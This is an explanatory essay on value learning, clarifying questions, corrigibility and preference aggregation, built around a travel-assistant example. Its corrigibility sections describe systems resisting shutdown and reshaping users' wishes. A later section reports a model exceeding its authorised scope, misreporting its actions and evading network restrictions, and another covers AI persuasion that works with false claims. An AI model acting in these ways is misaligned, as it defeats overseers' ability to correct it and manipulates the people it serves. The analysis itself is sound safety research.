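Only about one in eight of the agent's stops was to clarify a vague request, although offering a choice of approaches can also reveal what someone wants. People most often interrupted the agent to supply context or a correction, which accounted for nearly a third of interruptions. Some of these were presumably answers to questions the agent should have asked.

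Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may affect how often it stops. A high rate of asking therefore doesn't show that the questions are useful. Suppose that 16 of an agency's next 100 bookings are as unclear as Ana's, so that a reliable answer about each is worth 2.7 and the burden on the customer is 0.5. An assistant that asks about exactly those 16 gains 16 × (2.7 − 0.5) = 35.2. One that asks about 16 bookings where the answer changes nothing loses 16 × 0.5 = 8, even though it asks just as often.

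Experienced users seem to rely more on correcting Claude Code than on approving its actions. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% by the time they have had 750 sessions. They also interrupt it more often as they gain experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% at first. Relying on correction makes sense for work that people can inspect and undo, such as a booking that Ana can cancel for free.

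### When asking has paid off

Asking has helped most where people differ and the model can't tell them apart. In the 2023 study, participants disagreed on the average test case about as much as a group that splits 77 to 23, a little less than Ana's fellow travellers, who split 70 to 30. If nearly everyone had wanted the same articles, GPT-4 could have predicted their choices without asking them.

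The person must also be able to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies this with a simulated user and incomplete programming tasks, and treats it separately from whether the information is useful. For example, a shop owner can say who gets a refund but may have no idea how her website should store the orders. If so, a question about storage would be relevant, but she couldn't give a usable answer.

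Early questions catch most of what matters, but not all. A quarter of the way through the recorded Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients had revealed an average of 69% of the requirements missing from their first request. An agent that asks only at the start would have to draw out the other 31% before the client thought to mention them.

Once the main facts are known, more conversation adds little. When Park, Zou and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, or 96 minutes of talking, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Extra questions can even do harm. *Asking What Matters* reports that irrelevant or unusable answers cancel out any benefit from the additional information.

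Training a model to ask more also makes it ask when it shouldn't. Wu, Galley and colleagues tried CollabLLM on questions that carried labels as clear or ambiguous, a kind of task it hadn't trained on:

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Original model | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification on far more of the ambiguous questions than the original model did, but also on more than a quarter of the clear ones. If a needless question is as bad as a missed one, CollabLLM makes better decisions than the original only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous. But for Ana's agency, failing to ask an unclear customer loses 2.2 and needlessly asking a clear one loses 0.5, so a model with CollabLLM's error rates would do better than the original once about one booking in ten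 was unclear.

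## Whether a system that learns goals stays open to correction

An assistant that asks the right question at the right time is useful only if it accepts the answer, including "stop". Most goals give a system some reason not to stop. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

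Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and others, in which such a system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" even though rational agents have reasons to resist. ARCHES compares a system that is not corrigible to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him by using legal technicalities or manipulating people. Supporters of value learning hope that uncertainty about the goal will make a system corrigible without any special rule.

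### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that could be good or bad for a person. It can act without giving her a chance to object, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

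Suppose Ana is away on her trip, and her assistant is considering moving her flight home a day earlier. If she would be glad to get home, the change is worth 10. If she has plans for the last day, it is worth −20. Leaving the booking alone, which stands for switching off, is worth 0.

| What the assistant does | If it is 70% sure she would be glad | If it is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the flight without asking | 1.0 | 9.7 |
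| Leaves the booking alone | 0 | 0 |
| Lets Ana decide, and she is always right | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Lets Ana decide, and she is wrong one time in five | 4.4 | 7.88 |

If there is a 70% chance that changing the flight is good, making the change without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the assistant asks Ana first and she is always right, she approves a good change and blocks a bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Asking therefore adds 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who is always right is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even at 99%, the assistant gains a little by asking.

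Waiting helps because Ana's decision depends on what she wants. If a network fault blocked half of all changes at random, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the assistant would do better to act at once.

Even if Ana is wrong one time in five, asking her is much better than acting alone. She approves 80% of good changes and lets through 20% of bad ones, so asking is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4. An assistant that is 70% sure should ask unless Ana is wrong more than about 46% of the time.

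If the assistant is 99% sure that Ana would like a change, it does better to act without asking her. She still errs one time in five, so she would block a fifth of the changes she would like, and there are hardly any bad ones for her to catch. Acting has an expected value of 9.7 and asking 7.88. Asking would be better only if she were wrong less than about 2% of the time. At her current error rate, the assistant stops asking once it is more than 8/9, or about 89%, sure.

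Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If Ana blocks one good change in five, then under their formula she approves only one bad change in 17. But this raises the point at which the assistant stops asking by just one percentage point, from 89% to 90%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

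A system is sometimes right to ignore a person. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, for example, shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't make a system safe just by making it as unsure as possible about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot achieves most when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces what it achieves by more when it has many actions to choose from.

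### Fully updated deference

If the assistant is right to be 99% sure, Ana is better off when it doesn't ask. But if it is 99% sure when it should be only 70% sure, it changes her flights without asking her, though she could have told it that it was wrong. Changing them without asking is worth an average of 1 to her, while asking would have been worth 4.4.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. A system may defer to people while they know something about its goal that it doesn't, but it can learn that from them, and then its reason to defer is gone.

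In Arbital's example, a system thinks three goals are equally likely to be right and starts to pursue one of them. When it sees people moving towards the off switch, it infers that this goal was wrong. Two goals are left, and the system believes that people know which is right and would pursue it fairly well on their own. As made-up numbers, suppose a fully achieved goal is worth 10, people working alone would achieve 7, and a system that divides its efforts among several goals achieves an equal share of each.

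| What the system does next | Two possible goals left | Ten possible goals left |
|---|---|---|
| Divides its efforts among them | 5 | 1 |
| Lets people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves | 7 | 7 |
| Stays on, finds out which goal is right, then pursues it | 10 | 10 |

If the system could choose only between the first two rows, it would let people switch it off, but the third row is better than both. A system that can plan ahead will see this early, so it has a reason to resist being switched off long before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal, whereas in Ana's case her calendar is another. They write that if there were other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide.

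The objection matters because a system may settle on the wrong goal and then refuse to be switched off. A system that finds the right goal will serve people well even if it refuses. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It has a reason to keep people around only until they tell it the colour.

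### Whether the uncertainty can last

Astral Codex Ten also published Russell's replies to the objection, with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell says a machine should never become completely certain of something false. He says it should start with many possibilities and narrow them gradually, while acting cautiously, asking permission and continuing to observe.

A system that learns goals from behaviour sometimes can't become certain of them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for a choice that is best under one goal and also among the best under another. Suppose "price" and "rest" are equally likely to be Ana's goal, and she can choose between two equally restful daytime flights, one cheaper than the other. She will buy the cheaper one if she cares only about price, but is equally likely to buy either if she cares only about rest. Seeing her buy the cheaper one therefore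 raises the probability of "price" only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, however carefully she chose.

But lasting uncertainty doesn't guarantee lasting deference. Yudkowsky answers that a system stops investigating when it no longer expects to learn anything worth the effort, and it may still be far from certain at that point. It then acts on an average over the goals it still considers possible, as Ana's assistant did when it booked the night flight on a probability of 0.7. Arbital presents this as a dilemma. If people's behaviour reveals the right goal, the system can learn the goal by watching them and then stop deferring. If their behaviour doesn't reveal it, the system gains nothing by deferring.

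Russell also points out that staying on to gather evidence is itself an action people might object to, for example if the machine is blocking a railway line. The machine should therefore ask about staying on too. Asking helps if the machine trusts people's judgement about when to switch it off. If it is confident that they are mistaken, it has as little reason to ask about staying on as the 99% assistant has to ask about the flight.

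Russell also replies that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He adds that even if they left out the exactly right goal, one that delivered 99.9% of the value would probably serve people better than their own unaided efforts. Yudkowsky replies that any learning rule anyone now knows how to write would leave the machine with a goal far from what people value, even after it had seen all the evidence it thought worth collecting.

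A wider range of candidate goals makes deferring more attractive than guessing, as the drop from 5 to 1 in the table shows, but it does nothing to make deferring better than learning. It also doesn't ensure that the system learns the right goal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any goal can fit a person's behaviour if the system has the wrong account of her mistakes. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on this point, at least for a machine with very broad power. A flight assistant needs far fewer candidate goals, and people soon complain about its mistakes.

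Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone knew how to make modern neural networks reason about a hidden human goal. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built in 2025 is evidence that this is possible in a small world whose rules the programmers know completely, though Yudkowsky had already granted that such worlds are easier.

### Building in the willingness to stop

If uncertainty about the goal isn't enough, designers could make the system accept correction whatever it believes the goal is. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested several ways to do this on a system that might contain a programming error.

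In his example, the system has the right formula for turning a person's wishes into rewards in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, the formula has a plus sign where a programmer should have typed a minus. In half of these faulty runs, one of the available actions is worth −50 to the person, but the system scores it at +54. It takes that action whatever she says, and ignores an order to shut down. This happens in 5% of all runs and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the game's highest possible reward of 2. Giving the system a wide range of candidate goals wouldn't help, because it would apply the faulty formula to all of them.

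| How the designers treat an order to shut down | What happens |
|---|---|
| The system works out whether to obey | A faulty system ignores the order |
| The program forces it to obey | It shuts down, unless it can avoid situations in which people can give the order |
| It receives a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it is working properly, so it is useless |
| It receives as much for shutting down as it expected to earn by continuing | It accepts the order if avoiding it has a small cost, and avoids it if that brings a small gain |

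Forcing the system to obey works best, raising the average result to 0.9 as long as the system can't get around the order. The last row shows an attempt to make the system indifferent to being shut down, but a trivial advantage is enough to end that indifference. Carey argues that people should be able to rely on a shutdown command if one small, verified part of the program works, even if some of the system's beliefs about their wishes are wrong.

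A different approach treats control as one of the things people want. If Ana values having the final say on her travel at 2, an assistant that is 99% sure should still ask her, because asking is then worth 7.88 + 2 = 9.88, compared with 9.7 for acting without asking. Christiano similarly hopes that an AI will learn that people want to stay in effective control. The assistant can be confident in its judgement about flights and still ask, but it has to be right about how much Ana values deciding, because it would stop asking if it learned 1 instead of 2.

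These measures work better together. Uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to ask in ordinary cases, and a separate switch protects Ana if the assistant is wrongly confident. Her assistant can't rewrite the bank's software, so a limit on her card will hold. Such limits become less reliable as systems get better at finding ways around them.

### Changing what people want

A system can also avoid correction by changing the person who would correct it. A value learner of the kind Dewey proposed gains nothing by forcing an answer out of Ana as long as her wishes are fixed. But if the assistant can change her wishes, it can make her want what is convenient for it.

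With Ana's numbers, the assistant has a small incentive to change what travellers want. An assistant that knows what every traveller wants averages 9.7. If it could persuade those who want rest to care only about price, their flight would be worth 10 instead of 9, and the average would rise to 10.

Hibbard's version was the AI that operates on its employer's brain, and his remedy was to have people as they are now judge the future. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens under that rule and others. They let the person's state of mind, θ, change over time, partly because of what the AI does. Designers then have to choose whose judgement counts. Two possible scores are:

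judged by the person at each moment = Σ R(s_t, a_t; θ_t)

judged by the person at the start = Σ R(s_t, a_t; θ_0)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is the AI's action, and R is how good the result is to someone in state of mind θ. The sums run over all the steps.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would initially hate this and rate it −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure +100. Over three steps, his ratings at the time add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises this total would try to convert him.

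| Whose judgement counts | If Bob starts as himself | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | The AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories | The AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories |
| Bob at the start | The AI never shows him any | The AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories |

The second row is close to Hibbard's rule. It protects Bob if his initial views are sensible, but otherwise it holds him to bad ones. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on what a user called Charlie approves of at the start. If he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking then, the chatbot will encourage them, even though he might have come to question them later. Hibbard tried to limit the problem by having his system relearn everyone's values at regular intervals.

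Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already come close to these scores. Recommender systems that learn from clicks count each click as the user's judgement at that moment, so they can score higher by changing what she clicks on. Flattery can arise in the same way. In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat vegetables, so it soothes them, and she ends up truly satisfied but eating badly.

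Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. Each rule either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best action under it. The mathematics can't distinguish manipulation from help, because the same numbers could describe an AI that introduces Bob to something he comes to love for good reasons. The researchers take some comfort in the fact that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles this.

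Leading questions are a milder form of influence. Suppose the assistant asks, "You'd like the cheapest, wouldn't you?", and Ana says yes. If it assumes this answer is right four times in five, like any other, the expected value of the night flight rises from 7.0 to 9.0. But if almost everyone says yes to that question, the assistant learns almost nothing from her answer, and the true expected value is still about 7.0. An assistant has nothing to gain from such a question if it models the effect of its own wording. Otherwise it may learn to ask it, especially if its designers reward it for being confident.

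The 2023 comparison by Li, Tamkin and colleagues found no overall sign that GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. But GPT-4 had no stake in the answers, unlike an assistant that earns its owner more when travellers choose day flights.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines how far an AI could change people's minds if it tried. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

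The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
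| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

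In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

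When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants were also paid strangers, and the AI had instructions to persuade them, so the experiments don't show that assistants steer the people they work for. But Ana may talk to her assistant every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase such effects.

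These results matter for the off-switch game because the game assumes that the robot can learn something from the person's decision. If the assistant sends Ana a long, fluent case for flying home early and she approves every change it proposes, letting her decide is worth 1, the same as not asking. Her off switch still works, but she has no independent judgement about when to press it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI systems that influence the people who audit them. Short messages that give both sides may reduce the problem, since the AI lost its advantage when it had to write like a person.

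### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

The robot in the off-switch game may be unsure what the person wants, but it always acts on its best estimate of her interests. Developers can't assume the systems they train will do the same, as OpenAI's recent experience with a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shows.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help, in October 2026, but shelved the release on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do without checking back. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests didn't accurately report what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use outside tools when that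 was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users about its work.

Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec had required models to act only within a scope that the user has accepted. The press reports don't establish whether the model recognised the limits it crossed, and a system that misreports its actions may be hiding them or may have just lost track of them. But the failures resemble the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, where it is hard to believe the model simply misunderstood what people wanted.

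Better knowledge of Ana's wishes wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose she has told the assistant never to spend more than €200, and has confirmed the limit in an interview. The assistant can repeat the figure and still buy the €240 day flight because that completes the booking. A clearer instruction or another question would make it more certain of the limit, but whether it keeps to the limit depends on what its training rewarded.

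Suppose, with made-up figures, that developers give an assistant 10 points for a finished booking and 5 for stopping to ask permission. They catch one in ten of the cases where it exceeds its authority, and deduct 20 points each time. Exceeding its authority to finish a booking then earns an average of 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 points, so training favours that over asking. Asking would score better only if the developers caught more than one violation in four.

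Something like this may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was hard to balance letting an agent push through obstacles against keeping it within its permitted scope. An assistant that gives up whenever a booking page fails to load is useless to Ana, but one persistent enough to get around the error may also exceed her spending limit.

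Limits outside the model, such as a block on payments above €200, can stop some of this behaviour but not all of it. Mint reports that a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, got around network restrictions during training on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A payment block also doesn't check whether a €180 ticket is for the right day, so Ana still depends on the assistant to act on what she told it.

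## How to combine the goals of several principals

So far, Ana's assistant has served only her. Suppose that it now has to book one trip for Ana and her colleague Ben, who want to travel together. By asking questions and studying past trips, it has learned exactly what each of them wants. Ana cares about the price and Ben about arriving rested. Plan X is the night flight. Plan Y is an evening flight that costs more than Ana would like and lands later than Ben would like. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plans are worth this much to them:

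| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X (night flight) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.45 |
| Plan Y (evening flight) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.48 |

A plain sum of the two travellers' preferences favours the night flight. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the assistant has no uncertainty left about what either traveller wants. It needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's preferences into one choice or ranking.

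The last column follows the rule in Hibbard's 2012 design, the one in which modelled people rate possible futures. Hibbard passes each person's rating u through a function f and then takes the average:

score(plan) = Σ f(u) / number of people

The function f always rises, but more and more slowly, so an improvement counts for more if the person is badly off. The square root is a simple example, although its slope at 0 is infinite, which Hibbard's conditions don't allow. Moving from plan X to plan Y adds 0.29 to Ben's part of the sum and takes 0.26 from Ana's, so plan Y, the evening flight, has the higher total.

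Hibbard wants the system to help most where people need it most, but he doesn't specify the shape of f. If f(u) is u^0.8 instead of the square root, the night flight again scores higher, 1.28 to 1.24. Whoever chooses f decides how much weight to give equality and, in this case, which flight Ana and Ben take.

### Exaggerated answers

Now suppose Ben knows the assistant will add up the ratings. He reports 0 for the night flight and 1 for the evening flight. The sums become 1.0 and 1.55, so the assistant books the evening flight. Ben gets a trip worth 0.55 to him instead of 0.2, and the value of Ana's trip to her falls from 1.0 to 0.55.

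Ana can do the same. If she reports 1 for the night flight and 0 for the evening flight, both plans score 1.0. The scores then show only that the two principals disagree, which the assistant could have learned by asking each of them to name a favourite.

Hibbard's rule has the same weakness. With square roots and honest answers, it picks the evening flight. But Ana can get the night flight by reporting 0 for the evening one, because the night flight then scores 1.45 and the evening flight 0.74. Hibbard's system questions models of people, but an accurate model of Ana will produce exaggerated answers if Ana would exaggerate.

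An assistant that serves only Ana can usually treat her wrong answers as accidents, because she would harm herself by misleading it. Once it also serves Ben on the same booking, either of them can gain from giving a false answer. Asking the same question again in different words helps to catch accidents, but if Ben is lying, he will give the same false answer both times.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

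The assistant can't easily tell that Ben has exaggerated, because the size of his numbers means little on its own. Doubling them all wouldn't change any choice he makes for himself, even between gambles, but it would change the sum. Moving from the night flight to the evening flight lowers Ana's number by 0.45 and raises Ben's by 0.35, so inflating Ben's numbers by more than about 29% gives the evening flight the higher sum.

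Hibbard keeps everyone's ratings between 0 and 1 because he knows of no unambiguous way to put different people's ratings on a common scale. This stops Ben from giving a rating of a million, but two people can still use the same scale differently. For example, Ben may save ratings above 0.6 for the best days of his life.

The assistant could rescale each person's ratings so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. With two plans, this always produces a tie between Ana and Ben, but adding an option that neither of them wants can break it. If the agency adds an overnight bus that both rate 0, Ana's rescaled ratings for the two flights are 1 and 0.55, and Ben's are 0.36 and 1, so the evening flight wins by 1.55 to 1.36.

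The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities up. His 1955 article, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens by conceding that the naive idea of social welfare as a sum had not withstood its critics. He then derived a sum from other assumptions. Mongin (1994) states the theorem as follows. Suppose that each person's utility u_i and an impartial observer's utility u all follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. Then

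u = Σ a_i × u_i + b

where the a_i are fixed weights and b is a constant. If the observer must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, a plan can't lose points for pleasing everybody. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the theorem also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs about how likely events are. Otherwise Ana and Ben might both favour a bet only because each expects to win it.

The theorem rules out Hibbard's rule if the ratings are utilities of this kind. Suppose a coin toss would give either Ana or Ben a perfect trip, worth 1, and the other a trip worth 0. Each expects 0.5 from the toss, so both prefer it to a guaranteed trip worth 0.45 to each. But with square roots, the toss has an expected score of 1 and the guaranteed trip scores 1.34, so the system chooses the guaranteed trip against both their preferences. An online post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it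 means for CEV*, argues on these grounds that builders of a friendly AI should give up any extra term for equality, and that the intuition behind such a term is untrustworthy. One can reasonably reject the unanimity condition instead, because Ana and Ben agree only before the toss, which will leave one of them with nothing.

Harsanyi's theorem does not settle the choice between plans X and Y. If Ben's weight is more than 9/7 times Ana's, the weighted sum picks the evening flight, and otherwise it picks the night flight. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by asking what a person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben expects 0.6 from the night flight and 0.55 from the evening flight. But equal weights have a clear meaning only if 0.1 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben are the same amount of something. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems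 without Tears* reports what the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection", which is that the numbers in the theorem may not measure well-being at all.

### Arrow's theorem

If the assistant can't compare how strong people's preferences are, it can still ask everyone to rank the options. Suppose a third colleague, Carla, joins the trip, and the group can also take the train.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
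|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Night flight | Day flight | Train |
| Ben | Day flight | Train | Night flight |
| Carla | Train | Night flight | Day flight |

Ana and Carla prefer the night flight to the day flight. Ana and Ben prefer the day flight to the train. Ben and Carla prefer the train to the night flight. Each traveller has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the assistant holds two votes in a row, their order decides the result. If the first vote is between the two flights, the night flight wins and then loses to the train. If the first vote is between the night flight and the train, the train wins and then loses to the day flight.

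The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In the middle of the twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking for the group. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions that such a rule might be expected to meet:

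- It works for any coherent rankings that people might have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow showed that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting doesn't always produce a consistent ranking, as the example of Ana, Ben and Carla shows. Stretching everyone's ratings to fill the scale fails the last condition, because adding the bus changed how the two flights compared.

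The theorem covers only rules that work from rankings. It doesn't apply if the assistant can compare how much better one flight is for Ben with how much worse it is for Ana. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that knowing how strong each person's preferences are isn't enough if the assistant can't compare them between people. An assistant can also avoid the theorem by leaving some options unranked or by drawing lots.

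Most voting rules give up the last condition, and they do so in different ways. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three well-known rules each produce a different winner from these ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Under the ranked-pairs method, the majorities form a cycle, so the narrowest one, A's win over B, is dropped and B wins.

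### When lying pays

Even after a group agrees on a voting rule, its members may not vote honestly. Conitzer and colleagues cite a theorem from the 1970s by the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite. It covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings, whatever those rankings are. If at least three options can win and no one person always gets her way, then in some situation a voter does better by misreporting her ranking.

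Under the Borda count, people can get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences. Of the four people who rank A first, B second and C third, two could pretend to like B best. B would then win with 26 points to C's 25, and the four would get their second choice instead of their last.

The theorem doesn't establish how often such chances arise or whether people notice them, and it has exceptions. In a vote between two options, nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less. Nobody gains by lying if the assistant draws one traveller's name at random and books what that person wants. Some questions also limit what people can want from the answer, and a suitable rule can then remove the gain from lying. For example, each person may simply want the final number to be as close as possible to her own. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who rate a chatbot's reply from 0 to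 10 and think it deserves 3, 6 and 6. If the developer takes the average, 5, the first person can bring it down to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer takes the middle rating, her lie changes nothing, because the middle rating is still 6.

An interviewer whose subjects know how it will use their answers therefore has to consider their incentives when choosing what to ask. If it asks Ana and Ben only which of the two flights they prefer, neither has a reason to lie, but it won't learn that Ben strongly dislikes the night flight. If it asks how much they mind each flight, both have a reason to exaggerate.

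Keeping the rule secret might make manipulation harder. Conitzer and colleagues say that people have less opportunity to manipulate a vote if they don't know the rule or the other votes. But they add that designers often can't guarantee that people won't find these out, just as they can't make a computer secure by hiding how it works. Secrecy also gives up a main advantage of a stated goal, that people can read it and object.

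Behaviour can be better evidence than answers. If Ben paid €90 extra to arrive rested on trips he booked for himself, the assistant has some reason to believe that he cares about this. He spent his own money, and did so before he had anything to gain by influencing the assistant. But once he knows that it studies his purchases, he may start to choose them with that in mind.

### How chatbot training handles disagreement

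Developers who train language models on people's choices between two answers combine many people's preferences, whether they mean to or not. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that a standard reward model treats disagreement as random error around one shared opinion. When people really disagree, the reward model combines their preferences in a way that nobody explicitly chose.

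Given unlimited comparisons and a model free to give each answer any score, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, that is, by how often a random person prefers each answer to a random alternative. If the 23 voters were judging three answers to the same question, C would get the highest score, even though 13 of them prefer B to C.

This rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual criticism that it rewards blandness. Many developers instead record only which answer in each pair the majority preferred before training. In this example, A, B and C would then tie, since each wins one comparison and loses one.

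Near-copies of an answer can also distort the Borda count, and language models often produce them. Suppose the model writes a fourth answer that is a slightly clumsier version of B, and everyone ranks it directly below B. First place now earns three points, second two and third one, so B scores 47 and C 35. B has moved from second place to first, though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

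Simple comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues describe one population in which everyone is indifferent between two answers and another that is evenly split between strong opposing views. If each person is asked once, both populations divide 50 to 50. Under fairly mild assumptions, asking each person to make two comparisons is enough to tell such populations apart. For example, if everyone judges the same pair twice, indifferent people contradict themselves about half the time, while people with strong views almost never do.

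Missing this information can do a lot of harm. Let η measure how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them, and suppose their utilities run from 0 to 1. When η is large, the best possible system achieves, in the worst case, at least about η times the total utility that standard training does. A high η increases the harm because people with a slight preference then vote almost exactly like people with a strong one. No method that sees only one comparison per person can guarantee that this ratio stays below about η/2.

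Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit. It trains the model so that, on average, people like its answers at least as much as those of any rival model. When there is a cycle, the trained model varies its answers. For the 23 voters, it would give B seven times in eleven, A three times and C once. That seems fairer than always giving the same answer to a disputed question, because each view appears in some of the answers over many conversations. It suits Ana, Ben and Carla less well, because they take only one trip.

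Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to counting every judgement equally. If most of the people who label training data don't notice a kind of insult, a system trained on their majority view will keep producing it. They suggest giving more weight to the people the insult would hurt, who also tend to know more about its effects. They also consider giving copyright owners a veto over stories that might infringe their rights, even if most users would enjoy the stories.

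### Bargaining

Ana and Ben could also negotiate. An agreement then has to leave both of them better off than they would be without one. Suppose they would otherwise travel separately, which is worth 0.5 to Ana and 0.4 to Ben. Ben will refuse the night flight, which is worth 0.2 to him, but both gain a little from the evening flight.

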